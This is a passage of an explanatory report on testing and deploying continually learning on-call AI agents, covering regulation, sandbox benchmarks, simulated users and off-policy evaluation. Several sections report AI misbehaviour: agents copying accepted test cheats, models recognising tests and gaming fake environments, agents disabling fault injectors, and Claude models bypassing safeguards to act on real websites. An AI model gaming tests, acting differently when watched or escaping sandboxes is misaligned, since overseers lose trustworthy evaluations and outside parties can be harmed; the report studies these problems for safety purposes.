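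Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file copied it. When the file said that a cheat had been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, only 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the file said that it had been accepted.

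The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. The result is therefore a warning about some models in some settings, and developers can test for this behavior.

Cheating also carried over to new work, but only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a second problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent started the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

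The small effect of notes is mildly reassuring for agents that learn through memory. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat causes lasting harm once it enters a shared memory or a training set. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat.

In on-call work, the accepted cheat might be a restart that silenced an alert without fixing the fault. If a team of agents shares a log of closed incidents, that restart appears there as a success, and other agents may copy it. Most evaluations test one agent with an empty log, so they would miss this. Developers would need to test the agent with the records it will actually read. They might also need to delete bad cases from those records, since agents can still read the method in a case marked as rejected.

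### What the rules allow

The rules below cover medical devices, aircraft and other high-risk uses. Most on-call agents fall outside them, but the rules show how regulators that demand proof of safety deal with products that keep learning after approval.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" makes it a new system that needs a new assessment. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered such changes.

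The Act therefore separates foreseen changes from unforeseen ones, whether or not people review the individual cases. A provider might be free to let a system learn automatically within limits it declared, while a competitor that retrains offline and reviews everything might need a new assessment because it declared nothing. CERRE gives an example of a change that may or may not be substantial: a retailer retrains its system for screening job applicants on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines.

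Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide to these requirements, calls this the prevention of bias feedback loops. An on-call agent would have such a loop if it restarted services, recorded the cleared alerts as successes and consulted those records before the next restart.

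These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It changed another paragraph of Article 43 but not the exception for learning systems.

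It also narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only improves a service's efficiency or automates work doesn't count. The checkout agent almost certainly wouldn't qualify, but an agent that keeps a power grid from overloading might.

In 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one. The manufacturer must also state whether people or the software itself will make the changes, so automatic learning is possible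 in principle if the manufacturer can specify it in advance.

Aviation is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers only models trained offline and frozen when the agency approves them. It leaves learning in operation for later. A manufacturer can't use the guidance to get approval for a system that keeps learning, though this isn't a legal ban.

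The Digital Omnibus also requires the EU to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Those requirements include the duty about feedback loops. The exception for planned learning is in a different part of the Act, so aviation rule-makers don't have to adopt it.

| Rules | Treatment of live learning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Allowed within changes that the provider declared and had assessed | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
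| FDA change control plans | Allowed within an approved plan | In use |
| EASA's guidance | Not covered, as the model must be frozen at approval | Guidance, published in 2024 |

A declared plan is easiest to write when the learner has few choices. Microsoft's engineers could have listed every repair Narya could choose and the range of probabilities for each. With a language model, developers can declare the training procedure and the tests that each version must pass, but they can't list which of the model's behaviours will change. Shao and colleagues found losses in skills that nobody was training, and a plan could have missed them.

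*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) illustrates how hard it can be to move a learned rule into live use. It describes a system that selects old bug fixes to show to a coding agent. A fixed rule makes the choice, while a learned rule runs beside it in shadow mode. The learned rule can go live only if the logs show, with a margin for error, that it would do well enough. Both configurations reached 80.0% accuracy on 200 test cases, and Iscan doesn't support using the learned rule live. The logs may never provide strong evidence about the learned rule, because the fixed rule always takes its own top choice and the system's safeguards prevent it from trying other fixes.

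### A frozen agent's record expires too

Behdin and colleagues can reply that the same doubts apply to an agent that never changes. The rule of three assumes that future incidents resemble the trials. If the company replaces its payment provider or doubles its traffic, 3,000 clean incidents from last year are no longer much evidence of how the agent will perform next week, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

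CERRE describes how this could happen in a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The others use the result, directly or indirectly, to advise on anaesthetic doses, set the alarm thresholds on the ward and allocate beds. The first vendor updates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients, under a change plan approved in advance. The ward alarm now receives scores that mean something different from the ones its vendor tested it on, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. The four systems together may be less safe, even though nobody has changed the alarm and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

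An on-call agent also depends on other systems. If the monitoring team changes how it measures memory use, a frozen agent that restarts services at 95% may start restarting healthy ones. A learning agent might adapt if its outcome signal showed that the restarts were unnecessary.

Freezing an agent makes a rise in failures easier to diagnose. If a frozen agent starts to fail more often, something around it must have changed, and engineers can look for it. With a learning agent, the cause may also be the latest update, or one from last week that only now matters.

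### Measuring both risks

A company could compare the failures added by drift in the surroundings with those added by drift in the agent if it knew a few numbers. Suppose a frozen agent's harmful failures rise by 0.1 per 1,000 incidents each week, and a reviewed release every four weeks brings them back to the starting rate. Freezing the agent between releases then adds an average of 0.2 harmful failures per 1,000 incidents.

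Suppose also that a learning agent keeps up with its surroundings perfectly and updates every five hours, but one update in 100 is harmful. A harmful update then arrives about every three weeks. It adds 10 failures per 1,000 incidents until engineers notice the first added failure and withdraw the update, which takes about 100 incidents on average.

| Arrangement | Time to notice a bad update | Harmful failures added per 1,000 incidents |
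|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with a release every four weeks | – | 0.2 |
| Learning, 10 incidents a day | 10 days | 4.8 |
| Learning, 1,000 incidents a day | 2.4 hours | 0.05 |

These numbers are invented. A reviewed release can also be bad, but this adds little risk when releases are rare. Under these assumptions, the small company should freeze its agent and the large one should let it learn. The result depends mostly on how fast the company notices a bad update, which depends on how many incidents it has and whether failures are visible.

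The drift that Shao, Zhao and their colleagues found would often go unnoticed in daily work, because ordinary tasks don't test whether an agent would refuse a dangerous one. They found it only because they kept separate sets of dangerous tasks. An on-call team could do the same with a fixed set of sandbox incidents in which the obvious repair does harm, such as draining a site when the others are already full. The team would test every version of the agent on these incidents and never train it on them.

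To measure the other risk, the team could run a frozen copy of the agent in shadow mode beside the learning one. If the copy's proposals gradually got worse while the learning agent's stayed good, the environment would be changing fast enough to justify learning. If the copy did as well or better, the updates would be adding risk without improving the proposals. The Rusting Pendulum and drift experiments did not compare the two risks. The first compared saved copies with a learner in this way, but measured only performance. The drift experiments measured safety, but on test tasks that stayed the same, so a frozen agent could not become outdated.

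Developers could also test the learning process as a whole by letting many copies of an agent learn separately in simulation and counting how many become unsafe. The rule of three then applies to entire learning runs. With thirty runs, as many as in the pendulum experiment, developers could conclude only that fewer than about 10% go wrong, even if all thirty ended safely.

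## How closely sandboxes match production

Three thousand incidents handled cleanly in a sandbox are evidence about production only if the two systems behave alike. Training depends on the same condition, because an agent that practises on a copy of the checkout service may learn habits that work only on the copy. Roboticists call this problem the sim-to-real gap, as when a robot walks well in a simulator but stumbles on a real floor.

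A sandbox may lack the background noise of a busy production system, and its faults may occur one at a time, each with one clear cause. It may have no users, or simulated users who are easier to please than real ones. The agent may also notice that it is in a sandbox and behave differently.

How much a gap between sandbox and production matters depends on what the developers want to know. Suppose version A of an agent scores 80% in the sandbox and version B scores 85%, while in production they would score 60% and 66%. The sandbox overstates both scores by about 20 points but still ranks the better version first. Developers who want to know whether version B can safely act alone, however, would be badly misled. If a sandbox is so inaccurate that it also ranks the versions in the wrong order, training in it may raise an agent's score without making it better at its job.

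### Snapshots that were too tidy

Datadog tests its investigating agent by replaying saved signals from past incidents. Barton reports that the early snapshots held only the signals tied to the root cause, which made the agent look more accurate than it was in real investigations.

During the checkout outage, the engineer has hundreds of graphs to check, some of which look odd for unrelated reasons. If the snapshot holds only the memory graph, the release log and the failed orders, most of the diagnosis is done before the agent starts, because whoever chose those signals already knew the cause.

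Datadog now also captures signals from components that share a platform, team or monitor with the failed ones, or have a similar name. It couldn't add these signals to the old snapshots because the monitoring data had expired, so it discarded many labels and regenerated what it could, ending up with 35% fewer labels. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%, but Barton says the scores began to predict how the agent behaves in production. Barton gives no figures to support this, though the lower pass rate is credible because it made Datadog's own product look worse.

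Developers who rely on replay must therefore decide how much to save before they know what might mislead a future agent. Datadog's method also selects noise by its connection to the failure, so it could miss an unrelated fault that raised an alert in the same minute.

### Background noise in a running system

*SREGym* (May 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live copies of applications. It argues against using snapshots, however much data they contain, because an agent working from a frozen record can't try something and watch how the system responds. It adds noise to the copies by causing small disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as restarting another program or dropping some network traffic. Two disturbances begin every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes. Each agent tried every problem three times with the noise and three times without it.

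| Agent (model) | Correct diagnosis, quiet | Correct diagnosis, noisy | Mitigated, quiet | Mitigated, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Stratus (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Different agents achieved the best scores for diagnosis (72.6%) and mitigation (78.5%), both in the system without noise. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes the noise, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but ignored it.

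Noise also changed how the agents compared at mitigation. Stratus is built for operations work, while Claude Code is a general coding agent. When both used the same model, they did about equally well without noise, but Claude Code was 15 points ahead with it. A developer who compared their repairs only in a quiet sandbox would have missed that difference.

Stratus's high score on the quiet system raises another doubt. SREGym attributes it to a mechanism that undoes a failed repair and tries again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus made an average of 3.82 attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.88 when it was right. Across all the agents, 22–62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a successful mitigation. The extra attempts only take time in a sandbox, but on the real checkout service each would be another change to a system that customers were using. Training on this score would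 therefore encourage repeated repair attempts, which are much more dangerous in production.

### Faults that come one at a time

Older outage benchmarks mostly inject a single fault into a healthy system. Some inject only a symptom, for instance by repeatedly killing a program, so the only real repair is to stop the tool that kills it. SREGym has 90 problems, of which 34 come from two of these benchmarks, 43 resemble the older ones, and 13 involve kinds of failure that the two benchmarks lacked, such as failing disks and faults that interact. Without noise, the three agents with stronger models diagnosed and repaired 58–64% of the older problems, but only 15–28% of the new kinds. The figures for the new kinds are unstable because they rest on only 13 problems, and Claude Code did better on those with noise than without.

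One of the new kinds is a metastable failure, in which an overloaded system keeps itself overloaded. In SREGym's example, a service gives up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of computing power makes requests time out, and the retries multiply the load, which causes more time-outs long after the shortage has ended. The agents usually noticed the bad retry settings, but none identified both those settings and the resource limit that had let the overload begin.

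Tian and colleagues went further with SRE-Marathon. About 60 faults occur in a running application over an hour, with about six active at once on average. Half an hour of observation follows. Nobody tells the agent that an incident has begun. Every two minutes it receives all the alerts so far and has up to 110 seconds to work. Each fault disappears after 4 to 12 minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

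### What 41.3 out of 100 means

The best method's score of 41.3 doesn't mean that it handled 41% of the faults. For each fault, let $a$ be 1 if the agent links the right alerts to an incident, $b$ be 1 if it names exactly the service and component at fault, and $c$ be 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Otherwise they are 0. The fault then earns

$$\frac{a + ab + abc}{3},$$

and the score is 100 times the average over all faults. (It is halved if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, which none did.) An agent could get 33 points just by sorting alerts. One method linked 76.8% of the faults to incidents, diagnosed none of them correctly, and scored 25.6.

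The winning method groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn. It linked 77.5% of faults to incidents and located 49.1%, but repaired only 1.7%. No method repaired more than 2.4%. A script that uses no language model came second, with a score of 33.5.

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | One problem at a time | About 60 in an hour, overlapping |
| Starting point | A task to diagnose and repair a failure | A stream of alerts |
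| Time available | Up to 30 minutes | 4–12 minutes per fault |
| Score | Share of runs that passed | Partial credit for three stages |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna |

Subtracting 41.3 from 78.5 would therefore be meaningless. But both benchmarks used Kimi K2.5, so a rough comparison is possible. Kimi K2.5 running in Stratus diagnosed and repaired 26.7% of SREGym's problems with noise. In SRE-Marathon, nine methods that used the model together handled only one fault from start to finish. Much of this difference may come from the time limit. In SREGym, Stratus with Kimi K2.5 took over 21 minutes on average to end an incident, counting time-outs as 30 minutes, so it would rarely have met a 12-minute deadline.

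Tian and colleagues also gave one agent lighter loads. It repaired 50% of the faults when there were five, 18% when there were ten, and 0.6% in the full run. Its success at linking alerts to incidents fell much less, from 80% to 69%. They caution that the comparison isn't a controlled test of load, because the lighter runs also left the faults in place until the end.

Unlike a tidy sandbox, SRE-Marathon is far busier than an ordinary day in production, with a fault every minute in one application. Tian and colleagues say they designed it to put agents under stress. They also chose affordable models over the most capable ones. The contrast between the two benchmarks still suggests that scores on single faults overstate what an agent can do when incidents overlap, though neither shows by how much. Overlapping faults also make wrong repairs more likely to do harm. With Kimi K2.5, four of the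 nine methods left users with 24–51% more failed or slow requests than if nobody had acted.

### Customers who never lose patience

A sandbox for the checkout service usually has a program that sends orders in place of customers. Real customers behave differently during an outage. Some press the button again, which adds load to a service that is already failing, and others give up, which lowers the number of errors even though nothing has been fixed. The sandbox also usually lacks the engineers on other teams, who may be changing the same system.

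Cursor turned to live data because it found programmers harder to simulate than their computers, and research on simulated users supports this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models, all playing the customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks and talking to the same agent. The models were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. The agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers.

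The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more lifelike. Four models trained specifically to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below the best general models. The human participants were paid to play a role, so real customers with real money at stake might differ even more from the models. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also describes simulated users as more polite than real ones and more likely to ask questions.

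Simulated users also rate conversations too generously. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the conversations, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale. Training on such ratings would penalize an agent too little for the mistakes that annoy people most.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic copy of production may mislead its developers if the agent can tell it is a copy. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

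The collection consisted of chats and agent sessions, and the real agent sessions were mostly coding work, so the result doesn't show how easily a model would recognise a simulated outage. Transcript style also influenced the judgments, with every model rating transcripts written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because the models were asked directly.

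Research from 2025 suggests that models also notice they are being tested when nobody asks them about it. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of some test runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones. In other experiments that Li and colleagues cite, researchers altered this internal signal and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

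*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists several cues that can reveal a test to a model: rigid formatting (such as multiple-choice questions), memorised benchmarks, and context suggesting that somebody is checking a particular ability. According to the paper, larger models rely more on context. Developers can easily remove the formatting, but context is much harder to disguise. In a simulated outage, it might include invented customer names, a cluster created an hour ago, or a fault-injection program running beside the shop. SREGym hides its fault injectors from the agent partly because, in two older benchmarks, an agent could find the injectors and switch them off.

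Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that during training the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn a better reward in the fake one. Sequoia Capital is an investor, and Cassano gives no figures, but his account fits the research.

Practice in a sandbox is less useful if the agent can tell it from the real system. Suppose the on-call agent loses reward in the sandbox whenever it drains a site without checking the spare capacity elsewhere. It learns to check everywhere if it can't tell the two apart, but if it can, it may learn to check only in the sandbox, because that is the only place it was ever penalized for skipping the check. The habit may still carry over to production, since the same weights produce the behaviour in both places, but a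 sandbox score can't confirm that. Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse in it, if the model concludes that nothing it does there has consequences. Developers would then underestimate how careful it is in production.

### Where the copy meets the real world

Connecting a sandbox to real services makes it match production more closely, but also lets an agent's mistakes affect systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, during work that included tests with live internet access. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it expanded its restrictions on live internet access across its internal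 evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also ended some public evaluations or moved them offline.

Anthropic has also added an automatic monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company is removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for working around limits on their tools. Developers have to consider whether bad habits, as well as skills, will carry over to production.

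The on-call agent raises the same problem because the checkout service depends on an outside payment provider. In a sealed sandbox, the developers have to replace the provider with a stand-in, which will fail only in ways they have thought of. Connecting the sandbox to the real provider would expose the agent to real failures, but the agent's experiments could also disrupt another company's business. Training consists largely of experiments, so the developers should keep the sandbox sealed and accept that the simulated provider will be less realistic.

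### Closing the gap

Supporters of sandboxes reply that developers can build better copies of production. SREGym's fault injectors allow 3,623 combinations of a fault and a component, about 40 times the number of problems it currently contains. SRE-Marathon can generate a new schedule of faults from any random seed, which helps prevent agents from memorising one. The schedule can greatly affect scores, as the same agent scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 on three schedules for one application.

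Agents can also practise on records of real incidents. ResolveAI, which sells an on-call agent, trained its model SRE-1 by reinforcement learning with tools fixed at the moment each alert fired, so that the model couldn't see what happened later. According to Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, this raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8% on the same incidents. ResolveAI tested the model on 49 difficult live production cases, running each five times. This suggests that practice on recorded incidents improves work on real ones, but the evidence comes from a press release and concerns finding causes, not carrying out repairs.

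SREGym's designers report that Datadog used their sandbox benchmark when it released Scout 1.0, its own model for investigating outages. Datadog also tested the model on real production alerts, according to *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks* (Sugue, 2026). Comparing the two sets of results can show how far the sandbox scores are off.

Models can stand in for missing users, as long as developers compare their behavior with people's. Zhou and colleagues offer their index for this check. A developer could also have people play the customers in a small share of the tasks and see whether the agent's success rate drops. For outages, developers could replay the traffic from a past incident, including the customers who kept pressing the button, though the recorded customers wouldn't react to anything the agent did differently.

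The last way to deal with the gap between sandbox and production is to follow sandbox training with a period of supervised work on the real system. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor has to train in simulation first because people won't use a poor model, so they give no feedback on it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied part of the training infrastructure, called the live stage "the cherry on top".

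Datadog is previewing an operations agent that takes this approach. It repairs common faults on its own within limits the customer sets and asks a person to approve everything else. It learns from each approved change and gradually handles more without approval. In June 2026, TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) noted that nobody outside Datadog yet had data on the quality of its agents' fixes or how often they finished a repair without help.

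When engineers review an agent's proposals, a few dozen incidents can reveal a large gap between its sandbox and production performance. Suppose an agent resolves 80% of incidents in the sandbox, but engineers find that only 30 of its first 50 proposals in production are right. That is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so the sandbox score was clearly too high. A company with ten outages a day would know within a week. It would learn far less about rare disasters, because even 50 proposals with no dangerous ones would only show that the agent makes dangerous proposals less than about 6% of the time.

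## Whether the human response is a fair standard

When engineers judge that only 30 of an agent's 50 proposals were right, they compare each proposal with the repair they would have chosen. Offline review depends on similar judgments, because the golden answer usually comes from what the responders did. The responders may have been wrong, or may have chosen one of several repairs that would have worked. Nobody carried out the agent's proposal, so its result is unknown.

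### Several repairs can work

Google's on-call engineers label an incident by confirming which mitigations they applied, so the label records what ended the outage, which may not be the best available repair. Suppose the memory leak in release 412 comes from one new feature. The engineer rolls back the whole release, while the agent proposes switching off the feature. Exact matching marks the agent wrong, although its repair might have been quicker and would have kept the rest of the release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues themselves recommend switching off features over rolling back when dozens of changes have shipped in quick succession.

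Incident-Arena's results show how much matching an expert's repair can differ from restoring the service. Each task has a reference repair, and Fu and colleagues had usable records of the agent's actions for 2,967 trials.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent carried out the whole reference repair | 966 | 672 |
| Agent carried out part of it or none | 73 | 1,256 |

A grader that checked only whether the agent had made the expert's repair would have been wrong in 745 trials, a quarter of the total. In 672 of these, the agent made that repair but the trial still failed, so the grader would have wrongly passed the agent. In the other 73, the agent succeeded with a different repair. That count probably understates how many other repairs would work, because the benchmark fails any agent that changes a setting outside the task's permitted list.

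### Judging with the outcome in hand

Someone who reviews an outage a week later knows how it ended, and people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this tendency, called hindsight bias, in 1975 by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were also told how the war had supposedly ended rated that ending as more likely than other readers did, and mostly didn't notice that knowing it had influenced them.

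Knowing the outcome also affects how harshly people judge a decision. In 1991, the anaesthesiologist Robert Caplan and two colleagues asked 112 anaesthesiologists to review cases in which patients were injured. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they made the opposite change.

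Reviewers of an agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the evidence at 3:09 gives a 70% chance that the new release caused the outage and a 30% chance that a slow database did. Rolling back the release is the better bet, and an agent that always does so in such outages will be right 70% of the time. If a reviewer treats each miss as a fault in the agent's reasoning and teaches it to suspect the database first, it will be right only 30% of the time.

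Replay hides later evidence from the agent but not from the person who grades it. A company could reduce this hindsight bias by asking a second engineer, who doesn't know the outcome or which proposal came from the agent, to look at the evidence available at 3:09 and list the acceptable actions. This takes more time from the busiest people, so it makes most sense for incidents where the agent and the responders disagreed.

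### Estimating an action that people rarely took

Even an unbiased reviewer can't see what the agent's action would have done. Developers can sometimes estimate it from incidents in which people happened to take the same action. Suppose responders faced 100 similar failures of a server cluster and drained the cluster in two of them. The developers want to know how an agent that always drains would have done.

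The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, the same kind of correction that statisticians use for logs from an older version of an agent:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of incidents, $x_i$ is the situation in incident $i$, $a_i$ is the action the responders took, and $r_i$ is the reward, which is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if it failed. The responders' probability of choosing that action in that situation is $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$, and the agent's is $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$. $\hat{V}$ estimates the average reward the agent would have received.

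An agent that always drains has $\pi = 1$ for draining and $\pi = 0$ for everything else, so the 98 other incidents get a weight of 0 and drop out. The responders drained in 2% of cases, so each drain gets a weight of 1 / 0.02, or 50. The whole estimate now depends on two incidents:

| Drains that succeeded | Calculation | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two | (50 + 50) / 100 | 1.0 |
| One | 50 / 100 | 0.5 |
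| Neither | 0 / 100 | 0 |

If one of the two drains had failed, the estimated success rate would have been 50% instead of 100%. With two successes out of two, we can be 95% confident only that draining works more than 22% of the time. The developers would need about 1,500 incidents of this kind to see 30 drains.

The estimate can even exceed 1, which is impossible for a success rate. If the responders' true probability of draining was 2% but they happened to drain three times, and all three drains worked, the formula gives 1.5. A common correction, which Iscan includes in the memory system for coding agents, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This lowers the estimate to 1.0, but it is still based on three incidents.

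The method also assumes that the logged drains are a fair guide to what would have happened if engineers had drained the cluster at other times. Engineers may have drained it only when they knew that other sites had spare capacity. If the log doesn't record spare capacity, the result is the same confounding that made a useless restart look effective, and the weights can't remove it. If the company's instructions forbid draining, $\mu$ is 0 and the log contains no evidence about draining.

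Most outages require several decisions, which makes the problem much worse. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain that the weight of a whole case is the product of the ratios for its decisions. If the agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, a case counts only if the responders made the agent's choice every time. If they agree with the agent on half of the decisions, and each agreement is independent of the others, only about one in 1,000 cases still counts after ten decisions. Logs are therefore most useful for judging an agent that behaves much as people do, but developers most need the estimate where it behaves differently.

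### The AI Clinician

This problem arose in medicine in 2018, when Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care patients' records how to treat sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give and when.

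*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a system that sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 treatments in each, each combining one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five of vasopressor. It picks the treatment that the records suggest will most reduce deaths. The researchers estimated from past records that its policy had a higher value than the doctors' actual decisions. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave.

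Russell Jeter and three colleagues replied in 2019 that the same kind of estimate could make giving no drugs look better than what the doctors did. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, answered that this happened because the weighting for a no-drug policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that their own system didn't have this bias, because otherwise it would have recommended no treatment too. They also pointed out that Jeter's group had tested a different model on a small part of the data.

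Their reply shows that the system didn't simply favour untreated patients, but doesn't establish that the system's treatments were better. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that little can be inferred where the doctors' and the system's choices differ, whoever was right. They had limited the system to treatments that doctors gave reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237, 5% or fewer had, so each patient who had would get a weight of at least 20 for that one decision.

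They also reported that their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This is a good check of how well the model reproduces the doctors' treatment, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors seldom gave.

Three of the AI Clinician's creators had already helped write the 2018 paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which showed how misleading such estimates can be. In data from 19,275 patients with sepsis, learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The data did not show what happened to such patients without treatment, so the algorithm rated a rarely tried option as potentially better.

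The researchers then estimated how good each policy was in several ways, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100, with a discount for longer stays. The doctors' treatment scored about 30. One method gave the learned policy 70, even though a score of 50 would mean that every patient survived a stay of average length. A second method put the learned policy slightly ahead of the doctors, but it gave similar scores to no treatment and to treatments chosen at random. Under a third method, which didn't use a model of the patients, the learned policy no longer appeared to be ahead.

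Randomised trials have since tested a similar shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors, applied to whole groups of patients. Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, reviewed the evidence:

| Trial | Patients | Less fluid in first 24 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVERS, United States, 2023 | 1,563 | 2.1 litres | 14.0% died before going home, compared with 14.9% |
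| ARISE FLUIDS, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, 2026 | 1,000 | 1.1 litres | Median of 76 days alive and out of hospital in both groups |

Neither trial found a benefit. Of the nine non-randomised studies, four linked earlier vasopressors to fewer deaths, one linked them to more, three found no association, and one found a benefit only in patients with very low diastolic blood pressure. One of the four favourable studies used a newer version of the hospital database on which the AI Clinician was trained. It found death rates of 30.0% with early vasopressors and 37.8% with later ones.

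The trials don't refute the AI Clinician, because they applied one strategy to everyone, while the AI Clinician adapts the doses to each patient. But a hospital that had given all its patients less fluid because of the favourable records would have expected a gain that the trials didn't find.

The evidence for AI-guided treatment is still weak. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid management comes from past records. Zhao (2026) finds the same across medicine in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calling the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Zhao recommends testing a policy first on past records, then in silent trials (which engineers call shadow mode), limited use and controlled studies, as far as the risk permits.

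### Reconstructing crashes

Developers of automated cars can test the alternative more directly, because a computer can simulate a car's movements accurately. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has used such simulations to compare its software with human drivers. Its researchers use the records of a real crash to reconstruct where each vehicle was and how fast it was moving. They then put Waymo's software in control of one vehicle in the simulation and see whether the crash still happens.

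In 2021, Waymo published simulations based on 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. When its software replaced the driver who had created the danger, for instance by running a red light, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe.

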